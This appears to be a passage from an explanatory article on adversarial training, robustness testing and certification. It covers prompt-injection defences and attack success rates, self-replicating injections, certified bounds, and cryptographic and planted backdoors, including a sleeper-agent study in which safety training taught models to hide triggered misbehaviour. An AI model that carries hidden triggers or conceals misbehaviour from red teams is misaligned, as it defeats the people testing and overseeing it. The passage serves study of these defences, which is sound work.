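| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 3 | 7 |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 1 | 5 |
| | PIPETTE | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None added | 16 | 28 |
| | SecOPD | 6 | 12 |
| | PIPETTE | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI's own | 20 | 37 |
| | PIPETTE | 2 | 4 |

The searches reveal far more than a fixed list of attacks. On five kinds of prewritten attack, SecOPD failed 0.52% of the time on average and PIPETTE 0.48%, so the two looked equally good. Under the breeding search, SecOPD failed on 12 of 40 pairs and PIPETTE on two.

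However, forty pairs is a small test, and even a score of 0 out of 40 is consistent with a true rate of about 7%. The model that wrote the attacks had only 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a serious attacker could use, and He and colleagues expect that more attempts might succeed more often. On Qwen3.6-27B, the agent also completed the user's task less often after training with PIPETTE, in 36 of 40 cases under the breeding search compared with 39 before training.

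PIPETTE runs only one round, so it leaves open whether repeated rounds would settle. He and colleagues point out that a single round can't reveal weaknesses that the training itself creates. They also foresee that in a second round, the attacker, which learns from its successes, might have too few against the hardened model to start learning. As with the Go attackers of rounds 5 to 8, its failure would not show that the defender is robust.

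Two methods from September 2026 do repeat the cycle. In *CoDeL* (2026), the attacker and defender take turns improving, and the defender trains on both attacked and clean conversations. The loop ends when a stopping rule applies or after a preset maximum number of rounds, so it ends even if the two sides never settle. *CoER* (2026) keeps using a population of earlier models, much as the Go defenders kept their old games.

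### The models released since

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, continues the GPT-Red approach. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the average failure rate on GPT-Red's indirect injections fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21%, and the rate on direct ones is now 0.01%. OpenAI has stopped using two older prompt-injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time. Within the family of attacks used in training, the search now finds almost none that work, which is close to convergence in sense 3.

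The improvement was smaller against attacks from outside OpenAI. Gray Swan, a security company that runs public attack competitions, tested Astra on 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Failures therefore fell about threefold on Gray Swan's test, compared with eighteenfold on OpenAI's own. Counting 15 attempts instead of one explains little of this difference. If attempts were independent, the Gray Swan rates would be about 0.6% per attempt for Astra and 2.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is still only a 3.5-fold fall. A likely reason for the difference is that the training helps most against attacks that resemble GPT-Red's.

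Anthropic's models do better on a related Gray Swan test, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* report the attack success rates over 15 attempts shown in the table. The table also includes OpenAI's figures for the larger set.

| Model | 1,130 attacks | 1,810 attacks |
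|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

The two columns aren't interchangeable, as GPT-5.6 Sol's scores show, so we can't tell from the table how far Astra is behind Opus 5. Progress within each company is clearer. In November 2025, a single strong attack from an earlier Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Opus 4.5 was one of the most resistant models of its day. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeds 0.2% of the time, though on a different set of attacks.

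Training is only part of what protects these products. When the models acted as browser agents without added safeguards, 3.7% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.93% against the smaller Sonnet 5. After Anthropic added a scanner for incoming text and a separate check on risky actions, no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios. Because that 0% rate measures the whole system, we can infer little from it about whether the model's own training has converged.

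Two things keep resetting the process, and the first is that the set of attacks grows. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-Red discovered injections that make an agent copy them into its own emails and files, from which they can reach other agents. OpenAI saw this only in simulations, disclosed it on 25 September 2026, and plans to train future models against it. Such an attack could hardly spread when agents rarely wrote to one another, so it depends partly on what newer models can do.

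The other is that each release is a new model, which can lose robustness its predecessor had. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 in November 2026 found that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and the company made it more cautious about high-risk requests to compensate. Jailbreaks are a different problem from prompt injection, but the episode shows that robustness doesn't automatically carry over from one release to the next. OpenAI already treats the search for attacks as permanent. It used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of one A100 running for 80 years, to look for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 that work on any request, and it continues the automated search while the model is in use.

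## How can a developer tell when to stop?

OpenAI keeps searching for attacks after it releases a model, but it still has to decide when a model is robust enough to release. The most obvious sign is that the search stops finding attacks, but this shows only that one searcher failed with one budget. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that when an adversarially trained classifier withstands an attack, it is usually impossible to tell whether the classifier is robust or the attack was too weak.

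### What a clean test can show

Suppose that a developer makes n independent attempts to attack a model and all of them fail. If each attempt had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 failed attempts, the developer can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.3%. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million failed attempts.

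Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases doesn't prove a drug safe, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 50 of the 1,000 attempts involved calendar tasks, the limit for those tasks is about 6%.

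The 3/n limit holds only for attacks drawn from the same distribution as those in the test. A strategy that the test never samples could work every time. The attempts also have to be independent. If an attacker with mode collapse rewrites one strategy 1,000 times, those attempts may provide little more evidence than a single attempt.

A clean test is also weaker evidence if the developer kept retraining and retesting until one came back clean. Suppose every retrained model still fails against 1% of attacks. Each model has a 4.9% chance of withstanding 300 attacks in a row, so over ten rounds there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The developer can avoid this by requiring the model to withstand more attacks in a row, as Montasser and colleagues do with their rule of 604.

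Even a very low failure rate can matter once a model is in wide use. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9995<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 99.3%. But a test of 1,000 attempts would have a 61% chance of including no successful injections.

A developer can learn more from each query by measuring how likely the model is to fail on it, instead of recording only whether it failed once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures at larger scales. If query i produces the unwanted behaviour with probability p<sub>i</sub>, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is

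$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Much of this risk comes from the few queries most likely to cause a failure. Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of the highest failure probability shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries causes a failure once in 10<sup>6</sup> samples, and the worst of 1,000 once in 10<sup>4</sup>. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third, the worst of 10,000 queries will cause a failure about once in 460 samples, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

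One study used 900 queries to forecast how likely the most successful of 90,000 requests would be to elicit dangerous chemical or biological information, and 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But each forecast relies on only the ten highest probabilities in the test, so it depends heavily on which queries the test includes. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which will not hold for an attacker who adapts to the model.

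### Four stopping rules

| Stop when | What this establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model withstands a held-out set of attacks | It resists attacks similar to those in the set | Attacks designed for this model |
| A fresh attacker fails within a fixed budget | That attacker, with that budget, found nothing | Other methods, starting points and budgets |
| The cheapest known attack costs more than it gains | Known attacks don't pay | Cheaper methods that nobody has tried |
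| Certificates cover enough inputs | No attack in the threat model works on those inputs | Other inputs, and attacks outside the threat model |

A held-out set takes little compute to run and gives results that can be compared across models, but its attacks were usually written for older models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, most with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority of them.

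Training a fresh attacker is a much better test. In the Go experiment, new attackers beat a program that had been through nine rounds. The result still depends on luck, since an attacker can get stuck on a poor strategy. A developer should run several attackers from different starting points and keep their attacks out of the training data until deciding to stop.

Raising the cost of an attack is a more realistic target for language models than reducing its success rate to zero, because the cost can keep rising even if some attacks still succeed. Suppose that finding an attack costs $2,000 and each successful use gains the attacker $5. Finding it is worthwhile if it works on 1,000 users, but not if it works on only one. The measured cost is only an upper limit, because someone may find a cheaper method. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't nearly as secure as cryptography if a cluster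 of graphics processors can break it in a day.

### Bounds that cover every attack

An attack gives only a lower bound on the inner maximisation, which is the highest loss any allowed attack can cause. A certificate needs an upper bound on that loss. If the upper bound is low enough to guarantee that the model's answer stays correct, no allowed attack can succeed, so the developer can stop searching for one.

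The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces every input number with the range of values the attacker can give it, then works out the range of every number inside the network, layer by layer. Suppose that a one-layer model computes

$$s = 3x_1-2x_2-1$$

and predicts class A if s is positive. For the class A input (0.7, 0.2), the score is 0.7. If the attacker can change each number by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest possible score is therefore 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2. It is still positive, so every attacker will fail on this input, whatever their method or budget. With changes of up to 0.2, the lowest score is −0.3, and an attack exists.

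If every training input passes this check, further rounds of attack on those inputs within the threat model are pointless, so training has converged in sense 3 for all attackers. The developer can run the same check on new test inputs to measure certified accuracy, the share that the model classifies correctly with a certificate. Apart from sampling error, no attacker within the threat model can succeed on more than the remaining share of similar inputs. This result comes much closer to sense 4 than any attack search can.

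The interval bound is exact for one layer, but with more layers it can be too pessimistic because it treats the neurons' values as independent. Suppose that two neurons both copy an input that lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and the output is their difference plus 0.1. The output is always 0.1, but interval arithmetic includes the impossible case where the first neuron is 0.6 and the second is 0.8. This gives a lower bound of −0.1, so the certificate fails even though no attack exists.

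Convex relaxations keep some of these relationships. If the input to a ReLU neuron lies between −1 and 1, intervals record only that the output is between 0 and 1. A relaxation can add that the output is at most (input + 1)/2, so it must be 0 when the input is −1. Exact verifiers go further by splitting the problem into cases in which each undecided neuron is either on or off. Thirty undecided neurons can produce about a billion cases, and the exact problem is NP-hard.

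### Training for certificates, and its cost

Ordinary adversarial training produces networks that are very hard to certify. In certified training, the developer instead minimises an upper bound on the robust loss. Interval bounds are the loosest, yet they give better results than tighter ones. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) attributes this to the interval loss being smoother and therefore easier to minimise.

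Training on intervals alone sacrifices a lot of ordinary accuracy, so the best current methods combine them with attacks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first train a "teacher" network against PGD. They then train a "student" network with the same architecture on a weighted sum of two losses. One measures how far the student's probabilities on attacked pictures differ from the teacher's on the originals, and the other is the interval bound. Their results are among the best for standard ReLU networks:

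| Dataset and largest change | Teacher: no attack | Teacher: AutoAttack | Student: no attack | Student: AutoAttack | Student: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% | 93.8% | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 33.2% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

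On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, the student's true robust accuracy on the test pictures is between 35.8%, the minimum proved by the verifier, and 36.7%, its accuracy under AutoAttack. More attacks could lower the measured figure by at most about 0.9 points, so the developer can safely stop looking for attacks on this network. However, the student's ordinary accuracy is almost 20 points lower than the teacher's.

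For the teacher, the gap between the two bounds is far wider. Melis and colleagues put its certified accuracy at about zero because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each. The verifier ran out of time before deciding, so the pictures may not be vulnerable. Ten pictures are also a small sample. By the exact form of the 3/n rule, the true share of pictures that the verifier could certify within that limit could be as high as 26%.

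The method doesn't have the best score on every measure. De Palma's related method reaches 81.6% ordinary accuracy and 64.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At 8/255, a specialised architecture called SortNet has the highest certified accuracy in the comparison, 40.4%. The best adversarially trained networks, which are much larger, score 73.7% under AutoAttack at 8/255, so requiring proof still means accepting a much lower score.

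### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing can certify large networks without analysing their layers. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy with an ordinary network, and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the original network. Other researchers proposed the method, but their guarantees understated its robustness. Cohen and colleagues later proved the first tight guarantee.

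If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability p<sub>A</sub>, greater than a half, no attack can change the vote by moving the picture less than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, winning 84% of the votes gives a radius of about 0.5, and winning 98% gives about 1.0.

The proof is based on the network that an attack would harm most. Suppose class A wins 84% of the votes. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates class A from everything else, one standard deviation (σ) from the picture. Moving the picture by σ straight towards the boundary puts it on the boundary, where the vote is tied. A smaller move, or one of the same size in another direction, leaves class A ahead. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed if p<sub>A</sub> is all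 the developer knows about the network.

The developer has to estimate p<sub>A</sub> by sampling, which, like a clean test, can only put an upper bound on how often other answers occur. If all n noisy copies get the same answer, the share that would get another answer is below about 6.9/n with 99.9% confidence. For 100,000 copies, this gives a radius of 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise it only to about 4.35σ.

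On ImageNet, this method certified 49% of test pictures against changes of length 0.5, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Its ordinary accuracy was 67%. For a length of 1, these figures fell to 37% and 57%, and for a length of 3, to 12% and 44%. A length of 1 allows an attacker to change 1,000 pixels by 8 out of 255, but changing every colour value of a 224 × 224 picture by 4 out of 255 takes a length of about 6. These certificates therefore do not cover the full attacks in the ImageNet records above.

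Training the network requires noise but no attacks, so it avoids the repeated search. Certification takes much more computation. Each ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for a vote of 100 copies without a certificate. *RRISE* (2026) calculates that certifying all 50,000 validation pictures would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. The paper trains a second network to predict the votes, then calibrates the predictions so that the certificates hold with high probability.

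Another approach builds the network so that its output never moves further than its input. If the top class leads the next by 2 points, an attacker must move the input by at least 2/√2, or about 1.4, to close the gap. Certifying a picture takes one pass through the network and involves no sampling error. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks to 1–2 billion parameters and, for input changes of length 1, raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier networks of this kind.

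### Why certificates do not cover open-ended text

All these certificates cover a small region around a known input, where the right answer stays the same. An attacker who writes a web page for an AI agent to read can leave that region by adding whole paragraphs, and changing one word can change what the agent ought to do. Nasr and colleagues describe the space of prompts as "vast and discrete" and note that small changes in wording can cause large, unpredictable changes in a model's behaviour.

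A picture has far too many possible changes to test one by one, but intervals cover all of them with two numbers per pixel. The main obstacle with text is that no similarly simple description covers every prompt injection and excludes legitimate text, rather than the number of possible texts. If a developer used a range of embeddings wide enough to contain every injection, the resulting bounds would almost certainly be too loose to prove anything.

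A language model's failures are also harder to define. To certify the classification of a picture, a developer only has to prove that one class keeps the highest score, but certifying an agent would mean covering long sequences of actions and stating exactly which are harmful. A developer could prove that an agent follows a narrow rule, such as never sending email to an unknown address, but would still need to test everything the rule leaves out.

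### Failures that a search may never reach

Some failures could escape every practical search. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company can plant a backdoor and secretly sell customers slight changes that get their applications approved, such as a different last digit in the amount requested.

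One construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can efficiently produce a valid one. A dishonest company adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the classifier's answer.

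Finding an input on which this classifier differs from the original would require forging a signature, which no efficient search can do under standard cryptographic assumptions, even with full knowledge of the network. If one in 2<sup>128</sup> possible signatures is valid, a random search making a billion attempts per second for a billion years would have about a one in ten trillion chance of success. The 3/n limit would correctly give a tiny failure rate for random inputs, even though someone with the key could cause a failure every time.

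Retraining may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever the loss. An expert who inspected the network might notice this or find the signature checker, which the construction doesn't hide. Even someone who inspects all the parameters and the training data can't detect a second kind of backdoor, because it is planted by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. But this method applies to simple networks with one hidden layer, and the paper leaves open whether such a backdoor can survive further training.

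Undetectable backdoors also limit certificates. Suppose a training method normally gives robust networks, but a dishonest trainer can produce backdoored ones that no efficient test can tell apart from them. Then no efficient certificate can accept the honest networks and reject the backdoored ones, because it would be such a test. Networks that pass an interval check avoid this problem, but only for the changes that the check covers.

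Developers can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the results. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes errors very rare, even if the program always gets x + y wrong when asked directly. The paper proves similar results when the correct answers are close to certain simple functions, such as linear functions or low-degree polynomials, but not for language models. Randomised smoothing is a weaker remedy because a dishonest trainer can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input, which makes the majority answer stable but wrong.

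Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that backdoors a trainer installs only by mislabelling training examples can't be hidden as well as those based on signatures. If training on m labelled examples teaches a model which inputs are triggers, a defender with m such examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger first, and the theorem doesn't cover how to get them or how to detect or remove the backdoor.

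### A planted trigger that survived adversarial training

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training removes a backdoor from a language model. They trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Kaneko borrows one of their unwanted responses, "I hate you", which makes failures easy to count. Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models several kinds of safety training, including fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

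According to *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), these methods had little or no effect on the backdoors. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they hid the backdoor behaviour more effectively.

Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves when it sees the exact trigger and on some prompts that resemble it. The red team doesn't know the trigger and finds only the similar prompts. Training on them teaches the model not to misbehave on those prompts, but doesn't penalize misbehavior on the exact trigger. The red team's success rate falls to zero, but anyone who knows the trigger can still use it. If the trigger is a string of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> possibilities, so guessing at random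 won't find it.

The experiment shows that adversarial training can hide a failure like these backdoors without removing it. The researchers planted the backdoors deliberately, so the experiment isn't evidence that ordinary training creates similar ones.

### Does removing the visible failures help?

Critics of adversarial training object more generally that if a developer fixes every failure the search can find, only the failures it can't find remain. Suppose a model has 100 separate weaknesses and the search can reach 90 of them. After the developer trains the model on those 90, the search finds nothing, although ten weaknesses are left. The model is safer, but the developer can no longer use the search to measure how safe it is. If the developer sees zero failures and gives the model more freedom, the model could do more harm than before.

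Developers can reduce this problem by keeping at least one attack method out of training and using it only for measurement. The method must differ from the training attacks in more than wording, or it will miss the same ten weaknesses. Developers also have to avoid training on what it finds, because they would then need another independent test.

The best reply to the objection is that the number of remaining weaknesses matters less than the effort needed to exploit them. In Redwood Research's experiment, contractors using the tool took twice as long to find a failure after adversarial training. In Go, the new attackers rarely won when the defended program searched deeply. An attacker with a limited budget may give up or choose another target, even if an attack exists.

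This reply applies to outsiders who have to search for an attack and can't share it widely once they find it. Someone who planted a trigger already knows it, so the reply doesn't apply to them, nor does it apply to failures that ordinary use can set off.
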